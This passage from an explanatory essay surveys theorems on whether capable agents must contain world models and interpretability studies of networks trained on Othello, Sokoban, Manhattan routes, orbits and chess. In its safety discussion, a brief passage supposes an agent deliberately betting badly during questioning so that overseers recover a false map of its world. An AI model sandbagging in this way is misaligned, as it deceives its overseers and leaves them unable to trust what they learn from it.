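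Interfering with the circuit would be a stricter test. In the most accurate networks, cells detect direction mainly because inhibition from one of those input types, called Mi4, arrives at a different moment depending on which way the image moves. Researchers could silence Mi4 in the network to predict which cells would lose their ability to detect direction and by how much, and then silence it in a living fly. If the prediction held, and other networks that had matched the ordinary recordings equally well predicted something else, that would be strong evidence that the network and the fly share a mechanism. A digital twin couldn't be tested this way because it has no Mi4 to silence.

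Running the same experiment on a language model and a person would require knowing which part of the model corresponds to which part of the brain. Nobody knows this, and a high brain score doesn't establish it, because the fitted formula can use thousands of units to predict a single point in a scan.

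## What a capable agent's behaviour must encode about its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked whether model-free learning is enough for an agent that can pursue many different goals, or whether any such agent must learn a world model. They proved that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out from its choices how its world responds to its actions. This doesn't require measuring what happens inside the agent, as comparing a network with a brain does.

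The proof depends on exact definitions of an environment, a goal and competence, so it does not establish that every capable agent has a world model. If it did, connectionists and their critics would have much less to argue about.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A city of 1,000 junctions would qualify if its traffic never changed. Closing a bridge would violate the assumption that the probabilities are fixed.

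The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in a sequence, and the depth *n* is the number of goals in it. "Collect the parcel, go to the market, then return to the depot" has depth 3. Goals can also be alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

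The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one in the same circumstances. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

*P*(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible courier completes a round 80% of the time, a courier with a δ of 0.1 completes it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to come this close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth *n*, but not to plan or have consistent beliefs.

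The questioner recovers a table of estimated transition probabilities, so "world model" here means a transition model.

### How a first action reveals a probability

Suppose a left turn at the fountain takes the courier to the market 80% of the time, and otherwise the crowd carries her to the canal. To find this figure, an examiner gives her a task. She must go to the fountain and turn left five times, but first she must choose either to ring her bell or to wave. If she rings, she succeeds only if she reaches the market at most three times, and if she waves, only if she reaches it more than three times.

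The courier can't influence how the turns come out, so her first action is a bet on the result. She will reach the market at most three times with probability 0.26, and four or five times with probability 0.74, so a competent courier waves to bet on four or five. The examiner then raises the dividing line from three to four. "At most four" now has a probability of 0.67 and "more than four" has 0.33, so she rings to bet on at most four. Because her choice switches at four out of five, the examiner estimates the probability that a turn leads to the market as 4/5, or 0.8.

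The examiner needs only the courier's first action, so nobody has to ride to the fountain. The estimate was exactly right partly by luck, since a perfect courier would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. With 50 turns, a switch at 40 narrows the range to between about 0.79 and 0.81. Repeating the procedure for every combination of junction, turn and next junction gives the whole table.

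An imperfect courier may choose the worse bet when the two are close. With a δ of 0.1, she can do so only if the worse bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed. Neither comparison above is that close, so she would still switch at four. Richens and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any *n* above 1 and any δ below 1:

|estimated *P* − true *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with five turns has depth 11, because each turn adds two sub-goals (turning left at the fountain and arriving somewhere) and the opening signal adds one. With *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.32 and the bottom is 9, so the error is at most about 0.19. At depth 101, which allows 50 turns, the bottom is 90 and the error is at most about 0.06. The bound is looser than the courier example needs because the proof uses a general inequality that has to cover much worse cases.

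According to the formula, even a poor agent reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, goals of depth 901 still guarantee an error of at most 0.06. Rare events are more of a problem. If a bridge gives way on one crossing in a hundred, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, larger than the 0.01 probability of the bridge giving way. Even a perfect courier betting on 50 crossings would make the same bets if the bridge never gave way.

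### Immediate goals and single goals

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. A courier who wants to be at the market one step from now needs to know only which turn is most likely to take her there. She may as well turn left whether both turns work 10% of the time or 90%. We can learn from her choices that left is at least as good as right, but they put no limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues proved that this holds for every transition, even if the agent chooses perfectly.

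An agent with only one goal can reveal very little about its world, even if it looks far ahead. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered an agent that maximises a single reward over time. They proved that someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn exactly *N* log₂ *m* bits about it from the best policy, where *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For a courier with four possible turns at each of 1,000 junctions, that is 2,000 bits, exactly enough to record which turn to take at each junction. The full transition table has four million probabilities.

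### Extracting a model from agents that often fail

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the questioning on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random walks of different lengths, with ten agents for each length. Agents at every length failed completely at some goals. That makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities on average:

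| Steps of experience | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped much less when the agent had little experience, presumably because questions can't reveal what the agent never learned. A rough calculation supports this. With 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each about 100 times in 10,000 steps. After 100 tries, its estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's own estimates.

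However, the appendix describes these agents as model-based. Each built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan, although the extraction program never saw that model. The experiment shows that questioning can recover a model from an agent that has one, even if the agent often fails, but it is not evidence that a model-free learner would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

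Many practical agents choose partly at random, and most see only part of the state of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, δ has to be below one half. A courier who tosses a coin to decide whether to ring or wave will win half her bets, which is always at least half as often as the best possible courier, and her choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the examiner watches which action she prefers. With *N* now the number of turns, the error is at most:

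√(2*P*(1 − *P*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.10 with 50 turns, compared with 0.06 for a courier who never randomises. With five turns it gives 0.54, which is almost useless.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions that work for agents whose choices aren't random. The examiner can ask the courier to bet on either reaching the market several times in a row or missing it on the first try. When *P* is 0.8, the probability of seven arrivals in a row is 0.21 and that of a miss on the first try is 0.20, so she bets on the arrivals. For eight in a row it is 0.17, so she switches to betting on the miss. If she bets perfectly, the examiner can tell from that switch alone that *P* is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

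The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. In a fog so thick that every junction looks the same, the courier can reach the market by wandering at random until she passes through it, perhaps without noticing. Wandering is good enough because the goals have no time limit, so the questions test only how well she places the opening bet. The theorem shows that a courier who bets well must encode the true probabilities, but it doesn't explain how she could have learned them in the fog. If her goals concern only what she sees, the best policy in total fog doesn't depend on the layout of the city, so nobody can recover the layout from that policy. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

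*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) approaches hidden states differently, through bets about future observations. It also requires the agent to do well only on average. Simple yes-or-no bets are not enough, because a courier makes the same bet on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. But if the examiner lets her choose between betting on the event and on a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds, the point at which she switches gives the event's probability. Nayebi also proved that agents need memory. If two past routes lead to the same view but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that treats them alike must lose often on at least one. The agent has to keep only the distinctions that its tasks test, so how much of a world model it needs depends on those tasks.

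### Changed environments and causal models

In the theorems so far, the goals vary and the world stays the same. The closed bridge is closer to the reverse case, in which the world changes and the goal stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision after being told what has changed in its environment. It proves that if the agent decides nearly as well as possible after each of a very wide range of changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. This model specifies which variables affect the outcome, which of them influence which others, and how strongly.

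A courier deciding whether to wear a raincoat may have records showing that low barometer readings go with rain, but the records alone don't show whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. She should ignore a low reading if she learns that a child has jammed the needle, but take the coat if she learns that the air pressure has dropped. Anyone who gets both decisions right is relying on the correct causes as well as the correlation.

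The examiner can also work out the chance of rain from her decisions. Say the coat is worth wearing when the chance of rain is above 30%, and the true chance is 20%. The examiner tells her that someone will make it rain with probability *q*, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2, which reaches 30% when *q* is 0.125. If she starts taking the coat at that point, the examiner can calculate that the chance of rain without interference is 20%.

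For small shortfalls in performance, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to decide well after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to decide well she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

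The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. The courier's decision about a raincoat qualifies, but the choice of route does not, because it changes where the courier is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. An agent that can handle fewer kinds of change would presumably need only part of the causal model. The theorem gives critics of connectionism a precise version of their view that correlations are not enough, but a network can learn causes too, and the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built.

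### A recoverable model need not be a model in use

Both DeepMind papers call a sufficiently capable policy "informationally equivalent" to a model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can calculate the model from it, though the agent may never do so.

For example, a programmer with a correct map could work out the best first action for each of the examiner's questions and store the answers in a list. A machine that looked up these answers would pass every test, and the examiner could recover the map from them. But nothing in the machine would predict where a left turn leads, because the programmer made all the predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use".

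Such a list could not cover every goal, since the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. A real agent that handled all of them would have to compress its knowledge, and a transition model is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect a working model inside a very general agent, but it follows from the limits of storage and not from the theorem, whose proof requires good answers to only a small set of questions.

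Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial, so finding a model in an agent's behaviour can mean little. Richens and colleagues' theorem is much more informative because the model they recover has to be approximately accurate. Neither result shows what happens inside the agent, so finding out whether it uses a model requires examining and altering its internal activity.

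### Whether real agents are competent enough

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent fully meets the competence assumption. They considered agents whose actions depend only on the present state and the goal, and proved that unless such an agent is perfect, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls compound over a long series of sub-tasks, as a planner's errors do.

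This doesn't refute the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof needs competence only at the examiner's bets. But the reliance on those bets is a weakness. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural and describe success at it as equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. An excellent courier might be hopeless at deciding whether to ring or wave, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to her. One could object that the theorem shows only that an agent which correctly answers disguised questions about probabilities must encode those probabilities. One could fairly reply that a truly general agent would have to handle these goals along with all the others, but that limits the theorem to agents far more general than most in use.

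Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had not. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when it went for the pen and paper. The test compares the agent's bets with the true probability, so inspectors must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. Where an agent fails the test, its behaviour can be misleading, because one can always construct a false model that makes its failures look competent. For example, a courier who keeps riding up to a closed bridge looks sensible to someone whose map shows the bridge as open.

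### What follows for Brooks and for safety

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world as its own model. The theorem tells us little about his actual robots, which had a few built-in jobs and didn't accept arbitrary goals. It is a bigger problem for the stronger claim that the same approach could lead to general intelligence. A robot that checks its surroundings at every step can often do without predictions, but the theorem's either-or goals require it to commit before there is anything to check. An agent that can succeed at these goals must already encode what its actions lead to, though it could do so without the central map that Brooks objected to.

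The theorem doesn't contradict Monica Anderson's version of "model-free", which allows learned models. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, and that this favours designs with an explicit one. The first conclusion follows if "learning a world model" means encoding the information. The second doesn't follow from the theorem alone, since an implicit model might hold the same information.

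For safety, the most attractive possibility is that people could question a capable agent to get the world model that proposals like that of Dalrymple and colleagues require. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, and it would be readable because the examiner chooses and names the states. If each question halved the remaining range, the examiner would need about six questions for each of the four million transitions in the city of 1,000 junctions, or 24 million in all. A computer could ask that many, but nobody can list all the states of a real city with its people and weather. The model would leave out any state the examiner didn't know to ask about, such as a weakened bridge.

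The dispatcher would also learn what the agent's actions lead to, but not which outcomes the agent is trying to bring about. The guarantee depends on the agent betting as well as it can. An agent that deliberately bet badly would violate the competence assumption, and the dispatcher could end up with a false map. Even honest answers may not reveal that a bridge gives way once in a hundred crossings, and serious accidents are often rare events like this.

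## What has been found inside networks trained without a world model

An observer can infer a model of the world from a system's choices even if the system doesn't use one to make them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the system. They can do this with an artificial network by recording the activity of every unit, changing it, and seeing what the network does next. Most of them study games and street maps, where they know the true state of the world and can compare it with what they find.

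Researchers usually use a probe to read facts from a network, but this doesn't show that the network uses those facts. Suppose a probe could tell from a courier's brain activity whether a church bell had just rung. The bell left a trace in her brain, but she turns left at the fountain whether it rings or not.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers leave the input alone, change the internal activity until the probe reads a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match. If changing "fountain" to "canal" in the courier's brain made her take the correct turn for the canal, her sense of place would be guiding her.

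### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader must track every flip to know the colours.

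The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given neither the rules nor any information about the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it wasn't relying on memorized games, the team trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

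The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself.

For the interventions, the team took 1,000 positions and edited the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They then counted the legal moves on the altered board that the network left out and the illegal moves it included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and that the network therefore can't have remembered from training, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The team had to repeat each edit in several successive layers,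 because a later layer otherwise tended to restore the original colour.

The linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is about to move. This is the exclusive-or relation of the staircase light, which no single weighted sum can compute. When the probes were trained to detect "mine", "theirs" or "empty", their accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). Researchers could also now edit the network's record of the board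 by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity.

The result holds for more than one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all seven learned the board's layout, with very similar internal features.

### What a probe's score is worth

A probe can score well because the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalysed several well-known probes by first measuring how well a simple program could do with surface information alone. Garg calls this the floor. For Othello, the program knew who had placed each disc but never flipped any, and it got 80% of squares right. The useful number is the share of the remaining room that a probe recovers:

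share = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear black-or-white probe scored 0.74, which gives (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20 = −0.30. This is worse than a program that ignores half the rules, so the score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear "mine or theirs" probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. That closes 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, calculated from unrounded scores, and is strong evidence that the network computes the flips.

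Garg's check gives less support to some claims about geography. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of places from the language model Llama-2 as it processed their names. Spelling alone explained 61% of the variation in location worldwide, since Polish towns tend to have Polish names, but the probes still recovered 63–77% of the rest. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33% of the variation and the probes between 22% and 36%, so the probes provide no good evidence of a map of the city. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also warn that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of geography.

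### Plans in a model-free agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examines an agent that has a goal, unlike the Othello network, which only predicts moves. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by a model-free method from 250 million steps of play, and its designers gave it no component for predicting what its actions would do.

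The team guessed that the agent would store any plan square by square. One set of probes predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. The probes used only the agent's activity for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the puzzle itself.

When drawn on the grid as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer path replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became steadily more accurate.

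To find out whether the arrows guided the agent, the team built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and added an arrow pointing towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90–99% of puzzles, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56–81%. Random edits of about the same size sent the agent and the box the long way in roughly 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively.

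This goes a step beyond Othello-GPT, because the arrows for boxes predict what the agent's actions will do to its world. The paper also shows the agent planning in puzzles where walls appear and disappear. But the arrows describe only what the agent is considering doing. They don't show that it could predict the effect of every possible push, as a full transition model could.

The agent's design also suited the task, because it had a separate patch of units for each square of the grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning with a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

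### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested a task very close to the courier's job. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions ("north, north-east, east") and trained networks to predict the next turn. The networks never saw the map, which had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

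The networks did very well by ordinary measures. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe could read the current junction from its activity 91% of the time. The team then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left the destination within reach.

| Training routes | Location probe | Same-state test | Valid trips, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
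|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips that long would contain a detour. Close to a third of the trips failed, so apparently one detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

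The same-state test in the table measures whether a network treats two trips alike once they have reached the same junction with the same destination. The streets ahead are identical, so the same continuations should be legal for both. The team generated 30 continuations that the network would accept after the first trip and checked whether it would accept them all after the second.

They wanted a test of this kind because predicting one legal move at a time can be very easy. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that always gives every column the same probability is right in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full, even though it doesn't track what is on the board.

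The same-state test is very strict, however, because a single mismatch in any of the 30 continuations counts as failure. If a network handled 99.9% of turns consistently and each continuation had 50 turns, it would pass only 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%, of the time. The random-wandering network's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a very good map. The test's strictness does not explain the results of the other two networks, because they failed the detours too. They also did badly on a companion test of whether a network can tell two different junctions apart, which the random-wandering network passed almost perfectly.

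The team also drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked far more like Manhattan.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports finding a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan inside that network. Junctions that allow the same turns have similar representations. Both findings can be right, because giving directions takes more than a map. A courier with a perfect map can still lose track of where she is on it, or misread it when choosing a turn, and anyone who drew a map from her directions alone would get the streets wrong. The paper therefore recommends studying how a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and uses both, instead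 of looking for a single "world model" in one layer.

What a network learns also depends on what it is trained to predict. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks that learned to predict several turns ahead scored better on the same-state test. Adding a constraint that tied their internal states to those on real future routes made them more robust to detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used deeper, narrower networks on the same task, because extra layers help a network keep track of its position. These networks' internal states effectively used far fewer than the 384 dimensions available.

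The effect of training data is even clearer in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two networks from the original study. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on the same-state test, and almost all its games stayed legal however many of its moves they replaced. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and replacing 10% of its moves left only 5% of its games legal. Experts avoid most legal moves, just as a shortest route avoids most streets, so a network trained on either kind of data learns little about what follows an unusual choice. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, about 110,000 instead of 20 million, which may account for part of the difference.

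### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton's laws explained why and could also be used to work out other things, such as forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could get from predictions like Kepler's to laws like Newton's. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems it had not been trained on.

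The team then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had worked out Newtonian mechanics should have needed only a few examples. Its forces were poor. When the team used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the right law every time.

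The task may partly explain this failure. A planet's own mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, and little can be learned about mass from positions alone. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions it received. The study shows that a network can predict very accurately without learning the underlying law, though a different network might have found it. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the orbit study, also links the world model a network learns to the assumptions in its design.

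In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues reopen the dispute over Othello. They gave networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether each network gave the same answer for any two games that had reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a language model of the usual design scored 0.70, and one that had never seen Othello before these tasks scored 0.71. In another test, the team trained networks further to output the whole board. These boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The team concludes that a network often recovers just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

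This is hard to reconcile with probes that read 99.5% of squares correctly, unless a network can contain information that it doesn't build on when it learns something new. The probes measured whether the information was available, and the new tasks measured whether the network built on it.

### Chess networks under attack

A network can make legal moves nearly all the time and still fail against an opponent that tries to provoke illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and played them against a program that made only legal moves, but chose those most likely to draw an illegal reply. All 24 networks made at least one illegal move against it. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. Yet one trained on 10 million random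 games made an illegal move against the program from 97% of starting positions.

Networks trained on human games resisted the attack better, which seems to contradict the results from Manhattan and Othello. One of them, trained on 16 million games, lost to the attack from only about 39% of openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network's moves kept returning the game to familiar positions. When they began games with random legal moves, the attack succeeded more often the longer the random opening was, reaching 86% after 30 moves by each player. Some of their other networks suddenly became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess are the same after that point, so what those networks had learned was tied to the move number.

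The study is also a good example of the church bell problem. Linear probes could read the chess board from the networks, but attacks designed to confuse the probes were weak. In the networks with the most training data, when such an attack did produce an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the board that the probe read, so the network apparently encoded the right board without using it to choose the move. Balogh and Jelasity confirmed this by calculating which changes in activity would most affect the probe and which would most affect the next move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the probe's output and the next move depended on nearly separate parts of the activity.

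These networks differ from Othello-GPT in game, size and training, and the probes read only their last layer, where a representation of the board used earlier in the calculation might no longer matter. But the contrast shows why a successful edit in one network doesn't guarantee that a similar edit will work in another.

### Several sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The same list of moves can therefore produce two different boards, and for some time the moves may not be enough for a network to identify the game.

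The networks learned related representations of the two games. Probes trained on one game could edit a network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as probes trained on the other game itself. Differences appeared mainly on squares where the two sets of rules were likely to disagree. When the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled square names, a single rotation of the internal activity turned one game's representation into the other's.

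A small circuit in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers selected the rules. The team edited it while a game was still ambiguous and measured the probability on moves that were legal under only one set of rules. Without the edit, 48% of that probability was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. Disabling the circuit made moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times as likely, but it reduced the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so most ordinary tests would hardly have detected the damage.

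The network behaved less evenly with a variant that differs more from Othello, in which trapped discs disappear. After about a dozen moves, hardly any of its training games were still legal under both sets of rules. When a list of moves did fit both, the network settled early on ordinary Othello. Probes then read 99% of the Othello board correctly but only 67% of the variant's. Editing an early layer raised the second figure to 77%. A network may thus keep a good model for common situations while a rarely needed one decays.

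Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game in the original Othello-GPT. They divided illegal moves into those onto occupied squares, those that trap no pieces, and those that would have been legal for the other player. The total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% near the end. The 0.01% error rate counted only the network's top choice. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from one another.

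The team also tried to detect violations without training a probe on examples of them. They measured how much the network's internal activity changes from one turn to the next and looked for shifts in the size of that change. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method ranked the illegal one more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is too unreliable to serve as an alarm on its own, and Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the activity they measured causes illegal moves.

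### One coherent model or many partial rules

Othello-GPT may produce what looks like a single model of the board through piecemeal calculations. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each handle certain patterns of discs. One neuron, for instance, fires after a move that traps discs, helping to update their colours. Enough overlapping rules could get nearly every square right in nearly every game.

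The two sets of results are compatible. The Othello and Sokoban edits show that some networks store facts about their world in a form that guides what they do next. The taxi, orbit and chess results show that such facts may be missing, unused or tied to familiar situations. The amount and variety of training data seem to explain much of the difference. A network trained only on shortest routes can rely on a collection of partial rules, because those rules never have to be consistent on other routes.

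Researchers could test whether a network has one model or many rules by changing one fact inside it and following all the consequences. Accuracy on ordinary cases can't distinguish the two, and neither can a probe. Suppose a network gives directions in the courier's city. Researchers find where it stores the bridge, edit that representation to "closed", and ask for directions for 200 trips. Half of these used to cross the bridge, with different starting points and some unfamiliar detours, and the other half never went near it. If the network has one coherent model, nearly all the trips that crossed the bridge should now take another route, and nearly all the others should stay the same. If only trips from the depot change, the network has a separate rule for them.

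Each existing experiment does part of this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited single squares, even on impossible boards, but checked only the next move. Bush and colleagues followed their edits through whole puzzles, but changed the agent's plan, not its knowledge of where the walls were. Chawla and colleagues came closest to editing a rule, although their switch chose between two sets of rules the network had already learned.

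A pass would be more informative than a failure. If only some of the trips change, the network may have many partial rules, or the researchers may have found only one of several places where it stores the same fact. The second explanation is plausible because Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Researchers could check by repeating the edit at every place where a probe can read the bridge. If some trips still crossed it, partial rules would be the better explanation.

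## Whether learned patterns hold in unfamiliar situations

A network with many partial rules does well until a case comes up that none of them covers. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionism has this weakness, because a network can learn one piece of a skill without learning the pieces that naturally go with it. They were writing about human thought, but their argument led to experiments on how networks handle new combinations of familiar things.

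### The systematicity argument

A tourist with a phrase book may know how to say that the museum is behind the church, but have no idea how to say that the church is behind the museum. As Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, point out, nobody knows their native language in this way. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They call this property systematicity, and they think that thought has it too:

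1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. If people build thoughts from parts by rules, this is what we should expect, because both thoughts have the same parts and follow the same rule.
3. Connectionist representations don't have parts of this kind, so a network could have either thought without being able to have the other.

Connectionism therefore doesn't explain systematicity, and a theory on which the mind works with structured symbols does.

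The first premise is plausible, and Fodor and Pylyshyn extend it to animals. They doubt that anyone will find a species that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but can't learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Connectionists mostly attacked the third premise.

One way to represent who loves whom is to give the network a unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "Mary as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this fails when there are two relationships to represent. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the network switches on the units for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people affected, and both verbs. It would switch on exactly the same units if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. A separate unit for each complete relationship would remove the ambiguity, but with 1,000 names and 100 verbs, three-word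 sentences alone would require 100 million units (1,000 × 100 × 1,000).

### Smolensky's reply and the dilemma

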